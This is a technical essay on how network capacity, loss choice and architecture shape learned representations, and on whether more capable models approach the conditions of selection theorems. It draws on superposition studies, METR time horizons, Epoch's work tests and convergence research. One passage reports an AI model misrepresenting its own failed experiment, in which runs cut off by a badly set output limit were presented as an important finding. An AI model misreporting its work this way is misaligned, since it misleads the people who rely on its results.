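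## How limited capacity changes the structure that is learned

Most of the theorems describe an agent with no limit on memory or computation, so even perfectly varied training data would not turn a network into that agent. Wentworth's repaired regulator stores no more than it needs, but it may need the exact probability of every possible state of the world. The language models that Morris and colleagues trained could store only about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with too little capacity has to save space, and how it does so affects what researchers find inside it.

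### What the best limited model leaves out

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, determines how accurately a given number of bits can describe something. Suppose a robot has to remember two temperatures, one outdoors and one in a cellar. They vary independently around known averages, following normal distributions. The outdoor temperature has a variance of 4, so it is typically about 2 degrees from its average, and the cellar's has a variance of 0.25. If the robot's mean squared error on a variable with variance σ² may be as large as D, it needs at least

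½ log₂(σ² / D) bits

when D is smaller than σ², and no bits otherwise. With an error of 0.5 allowed on each temperature, the outdoor one takes ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits. The cellar takes none, since a robot that always gives the cellar's average temperature has an error of only 0.25. (These figures are averages for a robot that stores a long series of readings together.)

Giving the cellar none of the 1.5 bits also minimises the total error, which comes to 0.75. Moving a quarter of a bit to the cellar would raise it to 0.88. The cellar should get any bits only once the robot has more than 2, and with 3 bits the best split gives the cellar 0.5 and leaves 2.5 for the rest.

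The best model with limited capacity can leave out a variable completely, even one that affects the robot's score. Whether it does depends on how much the variable varies and how heavily the task penalises errors about it. If errors about the cellar counted 16 times as much, the best split of 1.5 bits would be 0.75 bits for each temperature. Ignoring the cellar lowers the score only slightly, so a theorem that allows some regret may not rule out a robot that does this, although a theorem about optimal agents does.

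### Five features in two dimensions

A network layer has a limited number of dimensions, one for each number it outputs. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a car. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network represents each feature as a direction, and the layer's output moves further in that direction when the feature is stronger.

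At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. This overlap is called superposition, and the same kind of overlap caused the taxi network's wrong turns.

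The directions in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbours are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading for each of its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to each of the other two. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane this minimum is 7.5, which is the pentagon's total, so no other arrangement has less total interference by this measure.

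A nonlinear step can remove this interference when only one feature is present. The network subtracts 0.31 from every reading, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The present feature keeps a reading of 0.69, which the network can scale back up to 1, and the other four readings are zero. However, weak features come out too weak, since a value of 0.5 becomes 0.28 after the same scaling.

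The method fails when two features are present at once. If they are neighbours, both get a reading of 1.45. If they aren't, both readings fall to zero, and the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.45. Sparsity makes this tolerable because such combinations are then rare. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present in only 8% of inputs. A network that kept only two features would miss at least one present feature in 27% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81% of inputs.

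Whether a network should drop features or let them share dimensions therefore depends on how the features are distributed. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the condition for a simplified network that Shi and colleagues describe. The condition uses the kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. If the kurtosis is below 3, its value for a normal distribution, each feature should get a whole dimension or none. If it is above 3, features of middling importance should share dimensions. The robot's two temperatures are exactly at this threshold. A temperature that stayed at its average 90% of the time and otherwise followed a normal distribution would have a kurtosis of 30.

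Superposition can also lead researchers who use linear probes to underestimate how well a network represents a feature. If a network stores two rare features as opposite directions in a single dimension, the next layer can recover both almost perfectly with ReLUs, but no linear probe can explain more than half of the variation in either feature.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network must also compute with the features it stores. Suppose it must detect every pair of facts that are true together, such as "it is raining and the door is locked". With one neuron per pair, 1,000 facts would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that, when the number of facts is large enough, far fewer neurons are needed if only a few facts are true at a time.

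In this construction, each neuron receives a random selection of the facts and outputs the number that are true minus 1, or zero if none are true. Suppose each neuron receives a tenth of the facts. To check whether it is raining and the door is locked, the network averages the neurons that receive both facts. If only those two facts are true, all of these neurons output 1. If it is raining and dark but the door is unlocked, only the tenth of them that also receive "dark" output 1, so the average is about 0.1, which the next layer can easily distinguish from 1.

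The proof guarantees the saving only for extremely large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million facts, one factor in the formula for the number of neurons is about 25 billion. Tolerating errors of up to 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to 2.5 trillion. Ignoring constants, that is more than the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own neuron. Smaller networks may still benefit from sharing neurons.

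Computing with features takes much more room than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network design able to compute any function in certain broad families with m outputs needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 4,500 neurons for a million outputs. The number of dimensions needed to store m sparse features grows only with log m, which is about 20 for a million features. The bound applies to designs with a fixed number of layers that must handle the whole family, and a network for one particular function may be smaller.

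### The loss decides what to sacrifice

These proofs don't show that training finds such solutions. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, each nonzero 2% of the time. With the usual squared error as the loss, the network handled half of the inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small.

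The network that handled all the inputs gave each one a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codewords. To test this account, the researchers took the activity that one input produced and placed it on the neurons of a second input's codeword. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input. Which neurons made up a codeword hardly mattered, since a network built by hand from different codewords that overlapped little, with only three adjustable numbers, had a loss 12% higher than the trained network's.

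The power to which the loss raises errors can determine whether a network does better by sharing neurons or by ignoring some inputs. Suppose sharing neurons causes an error of 0.2 on the active output and 0.1 on 50 others, while ignoring half of the inputs causes an error of 1 half of the time. The average sum of squared errors is 0.54 for sharing and 0.5 for ignoring, so ignoring is slightly better. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.0066 and 0.5, so sharing is far better. Higher powers put more weight on the largest errors, so training with them is closer to the premise of the theorems about worst-case regret. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can therefore contain different variables because their designers chose different losses.

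A network can seem to compute in superposition when it is doing something else. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, an earlier version of this network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, even under squared error, but a follow-up study that Heimersheim co-wrote traced its advantage to an extra term in the task. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a network trained to detect pairs of facts learned a circuit much like a random mixture of the inputs. Freezing the first layer at random values led to a similar pattern in the next layer's weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear probe can already read every pair from a wide enough random network, so a successful probe for "raining and locked" is weak evidence that a network uses that combination.

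Average error can also be misleading. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that a layer can get fewer than one in 10²¹ of its outputs wrong on average and still fail on most inputs, if it has so many outputs that at least one is wrong for nearly every input.

### Superposition and the size of language models

Language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions. Many have vocabularies of over 50,000 tokens but layers of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps explain why language models' loss falls so regularly as the models get larger.

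One study used weight decay to control the amount of superposition in networks similar to Elhage and colleagues'. With strong weight decay, the networks kept only the most common features, and their loss depended on how common the dropped features were. With weight decay reversed, so that it pushed small parameters up instead of down, the networks kept all the features and their loss came from interference between them. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width m roughly halves the interference. The loss of these networks fell in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

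In four families of language models, the part of the loss that depends on width m fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91. Liu and colleagues calculated a similar exponent, 0.88, for the Chinchilla models. In their simplified network, if features were as unevenly distributed as words, dropping the rare ones would give an exponent close to zero. The measured exponents therefore suggest that the main effect of limited width is interference between features rather than the omission of rare ones.

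This is suggestive, but the overlap measurements cover only the last step of each model, which turns internal activity into predictions for each token. Liu and colleagues treat every token as one feature, and their theory leaves out the layers that process the text. Larger language models also tend to have more layers, which could reduce the loss for other reasons. A network might represent every token in superposition and still drop many of the less obvious variables that selection theorems are about, such as the state of a machine that the text describes.

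### How attention bends Bayesian updating

An architecture also limits which kinds of calculation a network can do in one step. An ideal observer updates its previous belief after each symbol. A transformer's attention instead takes all the earlier symbols at once and adds up a contribution from each. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what an observer with this limitation should do.

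They used the kind of three-state process in which Shai and colleagues had found belief states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or else stays where it is. It then prints one of three symbols. Each state has its own favoured symbol, which it prints with probability α. The limited observer starts with the long-run probabilities of the states, π, and adds the correction that each symbol would justify by itself. If b(z) is the belief after seeing only the symbol z, and zₙ is the symbol n steps back, the result is

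π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π).

The table compares this with exact Bayesian updating when the process prints the same symbol several times in a row, with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. It gives the probability that the process is in the state that favours that symbol.

| Times the symbol has appeared | Exact belief | Additive approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 83% |
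| 4 | 81% | 87% |
| Very many | 82% | 93% |

The approximation becomes overconfident because it counts each repetition as new evidence, even though an observer who has seen the symbol three times already expects a fourth.

The trained transformers followed this formula closely. When x was 0.15, attention to each symbol was multiplied by about 1 − 3x = 0.55 at each step, whatever the symbols were. The contributions from the three symbols pointed to the corners of a triangle, as the formula requires. Just after the attention step, the network's activity formed the fractal that the additive approximation predicts, which differs visibly from the exact one. The rest of the layer then transformed this fractal into something close to the exact beliefs.

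If x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so a symbol that suggests it was in one state is evidence that it won't be in that state at the next step. The contributions must alternate in sign with distance, but attention weights can't be negative, so the theory implies that the network needs two attention heads, one for each sign. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and made worse predictions, while those with two heads learned the predicted solution.

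The limits of attention determined how the network would calculate the representation that a theorem about optimal prediction required. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay in attention before they derived it, so their account of the decay is partly an explanation after the fact. The need for a second head is a better test of the theory. The theory predicts the wrong sign for the network's initial representation for the first two symbols of a sequence, and it doesn't explain the final warping.

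The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6, possibly because the additive formula can give impossible probabilities when symbols are more informative. With α = 0.9 and x = 0.15, two identical symbols in a row would give a probability of 121%. The analysis of the mechanism covered only one-layer transformers and a single family of processes, so it isn't clear how far the method extends to deeper networks or ordinary text.

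### Whether such departures refute a selection theorem

One view is that the theorems predict little about real networks because capacity is limited. A limited network drops some variables, mixes others together and replaces exact calculations with approximations, and the details depend on its width, loss and architecture. Someone who knew only the environment and the network's score couldn't predict them. On this view, researchers should expect to study each network almost from scratch. Widening a network might even change its method, as it did for some of Zhong and colleagues' networks that learned clock arithmetic.

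The opposing view is that the departures refute only a naive reading of the theorems, in which each variable has its own component. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks" that would have a neuron for every feature. If so, the networks represent all the variables, but as overlapping directions rather than individual neurons. Wider networks should contain the same features with less interference. Changing one feature should affect others in proportion to their overlap, so researchers could predict the side effects.

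The theorems fit the second view better, because none of them assigns variables to components. For example, Nayebi's memory theorem requires only that an agent's memory differ after certain histories, and overlapping directions can meet that requirement. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features in six levels. The lowest is that a network's activity contains some information about a feature, and the highest is that an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to. The memory theorem supports a claim at the lowest level. It takes further evidence to find the features' exact directions or to show that the network uses them.

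That evidence is hard to get. Researchers often look for overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a network's activity from a few directions at a time. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the directions the autoencoder finds.

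The sceptical view is stronger when a network has dropped a variable altogether. A theorem that allows for a small amount of regret can't guarantee that the network represents the variable, though the omission doesn't refute the theorem. Better tools for finding overlapping features won't recover the variable, because the network doesn't represent it. To predict which variables a network will drop, researchers would need to know how often each one matters in training, how heavily the loss penalises mistakes about it, and how much capacity the network has.

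## Do larger models come closer to the conditions of the theorems?

A variable that a small network drops for lack of capacity may fit into a larger one. Larger and newer models also make fewer mistakes and complete longer tasks, so they may be approaching the theorems' premises even if none meets them yet. If the theorems apply to trained networks, models that come closer to the premises should have more of the predicted structure. Comparing models can test this only roughly, because the newest ones differ from older ones in data and training methods as well as size.

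### Measuring regret and depth

The closest measurable counterpart of average regret is the error rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. If a perfect model could answer every question, a model that scores 98% has an average regret of 2%. But if 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score only about 95%, so a 5% error rate could correspond to zero regret. The error rate is also an average over only the questions the benchmark's designers chose. An ordinary mathematics benchmark doesn't include the paired histories of Nayebi's memory theorem, so a low error rate on it is weak evidence of which distinctions a model keeps.

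The nearest measurement to goal depth is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long a task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete the software tasks that the model solves half of the time. If mistakes that make a model fail a task occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 40-hour horizon would make one for about every 58 hours of human work. A long horizon therefore requires a model to make very few serious mistakes, or to notice and repair them.

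The 2025 theorem's goals repeat a single transition, whereas a programmer's week consists mostly of different steps, so a 40-hour task isn't a goal of depth 2,400 just because it contains 2,400 minutes. If each minute did count as a step, going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks at a failure rate of 50% would reduce the theorem's error bound for an event of probability 0.5 from 0.13 to 0.02.

A 50% success rate also means different things in the two settings. A robot can reach 50% on the counting goals by tossing a coin, but random choices would almost never complete a programming task that takes a week. Success on half of such programming tasks is therefore much better evidence that a model has learned something about its environment, though it doesn't show exactly what the model has learned.

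Worst-case regret is the hardest of the three to measure. Any failure researchers find sets a lower limit on it, and a single task that a model always fails puts it at 100%. Finding no failures doesn't set an upper limit, since the theorems also cover tasks that nobody tried.

### Nearly perfect scores and persistent failures

By the first measure, the best models are now very close to optimal on some benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. But on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports only 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

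The length of tasks that models can complete has also grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long and the model could already do most of them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then frontier models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

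The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

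A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and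 reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. We would expect this pattern if training mainly lowers regret on the kinds of tasks it includes.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

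The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two models can therefore have nearly equal regret on one collection of tasks and very unequal regret on another.

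A model that fails every task may still be close to passing. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet all ten only 14% of the time. If it met each one 98% of the time, it would meet all ten 82% of the time. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. But the remaining failures may be getting harder to find. Mollick (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

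### Why average-regret theorems benefit most

Suppose a model does most tasks perfectly and always fails the rest. The table shows what happens as the failures become rarer. The last column applies the memory theorem with a margin of 0.25, assuming the tasks are the kind of bets the theorem covers.

| Tasks the model always fails | Average regret | Worst-case regret | Largest share of draws in which its memory merges histories it should separate |
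|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 30% |
| 2% | 2% | 100% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.6% |

The average-regret theorem guarantees more with each improvement. The 2025 theorem guarantees nothing while worst-case regret is 100%, so it guarantees nothing even in the last row, which has one-fiftieth as many failures as the first. It could still apply to a narrower environment in which the model never fails badly, but someone would have to show that the model never fails badly there.

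Recovering accurate transition probabilities takes deep goals, with many attempts each, as well as low average regret. With 2,500 attempts per goal and a margin of 0.25, cutting the average regret from 2% to 0.2% reduces the main terms of Nayebi's bound from 0.065 to 0.038. Most of the remaining 0.038 comes from the limited number of attempts. Raising the number of attempts to 25,000 as well reduces these terms to 0.014.

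*What Capable Agents Must Know* predicts that predictive states, specialized modules and persistent internal variables will appear across architectures as AI systems become more capable, and calls them inevitable consequences of competence. The figures above support this for predictive information about common situations. They don't show that a model must have separate modules, or any information about situations that make up a smaller share of the evaluation than the model's remaining errors.

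### Whether models' representations converge

If competent models have to keep the same distinctions, their internal activity might become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that even models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated Huh and colleagues' main comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave 1,024 captions to language models from three families and the matching images to vision models from five, then compared the resulting activity in 204 pairs of models. One measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are the same. For example, the language model might place a caption about a sheep near captions about goats,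 and the vision model might place the sheep's photograph near photographs of the same goats. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the 1,024 items.

CKA can rise with model size even without convergence, because unrelated activity scores above zero and the score grows with the number of dimensions. By a rough calculation, the score for two sets of pure noise on 1,024 items would rise from about 0.11 with 128 dimensions each to about 0.5 with 1,024 dimensions each. Deeper models can also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Neighbour overlap is less affected by the number of dimensions, since unrelated models share about 1% of neighbours however many dimensions they have.

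To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly paired the captions with the wrong images and looked for the best match each time. They set a threshold τ that mismatched data would exceed only 5% of the time, and converted each original score s into (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s was below τ. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with models trained on video.

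A correlation of 0.45 is still compatible with some global convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, and conclude that the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. For instance, neighbour overlap uses only the order of the distances, while CKA also depends on their size.

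This evidence bears only indirectly on the selection theorems. Nayebi's corollary about matching memories allows any relabelling, and a relabelling can scramble which items are neighbours, so two agents could satisfy the corollary perfectly and share no more neighbours than chance. If models share neighbours, something beyond the corollary must explain it, such as similar architectures, similar data or a common bias towards simple solutions. The comparisons also use still images and captions, or video, whereas most of the theorems concern the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension to models of actions and their results as largely unexplored.

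### Random and systematic errors

Regret measures how much an agent's mistakes lower its performance, regardless of whether the mistakes are consistent or random. The difference matters for recovering a world model. Suppose one robot knows that the sticky door opens 30% of the time but randomly makes the wrong first move 30% of the time. Another always acts on the belief that the door opens 35% of the time. Averaged over the 25 counting goals, the first robot's regret is about 27% and the second's is about 2%. But an observer who repeats each question and takes the more common answer will estimate 28% from the first robot and 36% from the second, so the robot with much higher regret yields the more accurate estimate.

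In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided language models' error into bias, the error of a model's average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For questions with two options, one version of this measure is the chance that, after a wrong answer, a second attempt at the same question would be right.

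The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all from 2025. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, errors were more random when models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. This wasn't only because difficult questions take longer. When the researchers split the answers to each science question by length, errors were much more random in the longer half than in the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

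The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more systematic on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Part of that increase in randomness may follow from how error-incoherence is defined. If a model's accuracy on a two-option question rises from 60% to 80%, its error-incoherence also rises from 60% to 80%, because a second attempt is more likely to succeed. On easy questions, larger models may have eliminated most of the occasional mistakes but not the consistent ones.

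A more controlled experiment agrees with the results on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

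These results are mildly discouraging for the coherence theorems, which say that undominated agents behave as if they maximised expected utility. Hägele and colleagues go further and argue that it is very hard to make a system act as an optimizer, because exact optimizers are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. That small share doesn't establish the difficulty, because approximate optimizers can be a much larger share and training doesn't pick systems at random. Averaging repeated attempts can also reduce random errors. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

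Averaging works for exam questions but not for irreversible actions, where one unlucky attempt may be final. The experiments also used tasks with clear targets. Hägele and colleagues point out that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, the resulting bias could make up most of its remaining error as its other errors shrink. More capable models might then fail less often but more systematically.

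### Other explanations for the trends

Larger networks can memorize more, so a rising benchmark score could partly reflect more memorized answers. But memorization can't explain everything that recent models do. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and nobody had written down the solutions before. To measure how much memorization contributes elsewhere, researchers could compare models of several sizes on published questions and on new ones of equal difficulty. If the gap between the scores widens with size, memorization accounts for part of the improvement.

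A model can also perform better without its internal representations being better organized. Kumar and colleagues use their two skull networks to challenge what they call "representational optimism", the belief that good representations develop by themselves as models and data grow. They suggest that a large model might do arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems. Improving the first would then not improve the second. They expect such fracturing to do the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where training examples are scarce.

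Progress on open mathematical problems counts against the strongest form of that prediction, although mathematics is an unusually favourable case because its answers can be checked. The weak experiments and research plans in Epoch's tests fit the prediction better, but poor judgment can have many other causes. A direct test would be to find the units a model uses for arithmetic in calculus problems, switch them off, and measure how much worse its arithmetic in physics problems becomes. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether larger models share more of their mechanisms across subjects.

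Shared data could make models converge even if competence doesn't require it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the apparent convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. Gröger and colleagues' correction removes agreement that arises by chance, but not agreement on misleading patterns that photographs and captions have in common. If sheep usually appear on grass in both, a vision model and a language model may both place sheep near meadows, even though an animal doesn't have to be on grass to be a sheep.

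Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models also increasingly make the same errors. Two models may agree on correct answers because both have an accurate picture of the world, but shared mistakes suggest shared data or training methods, unless the questions make a particular mistake likely. Researchers could separate these explanations by training pairs of models at several sizes, some on the same data and some on data with different incidental patterns, such as sheep on grass in one set and indoors in the other. Neighbour overlap should rise with size in both kinds of pair if competence drives convergence, but rise much less in the pairs with different data if shared data drives it.
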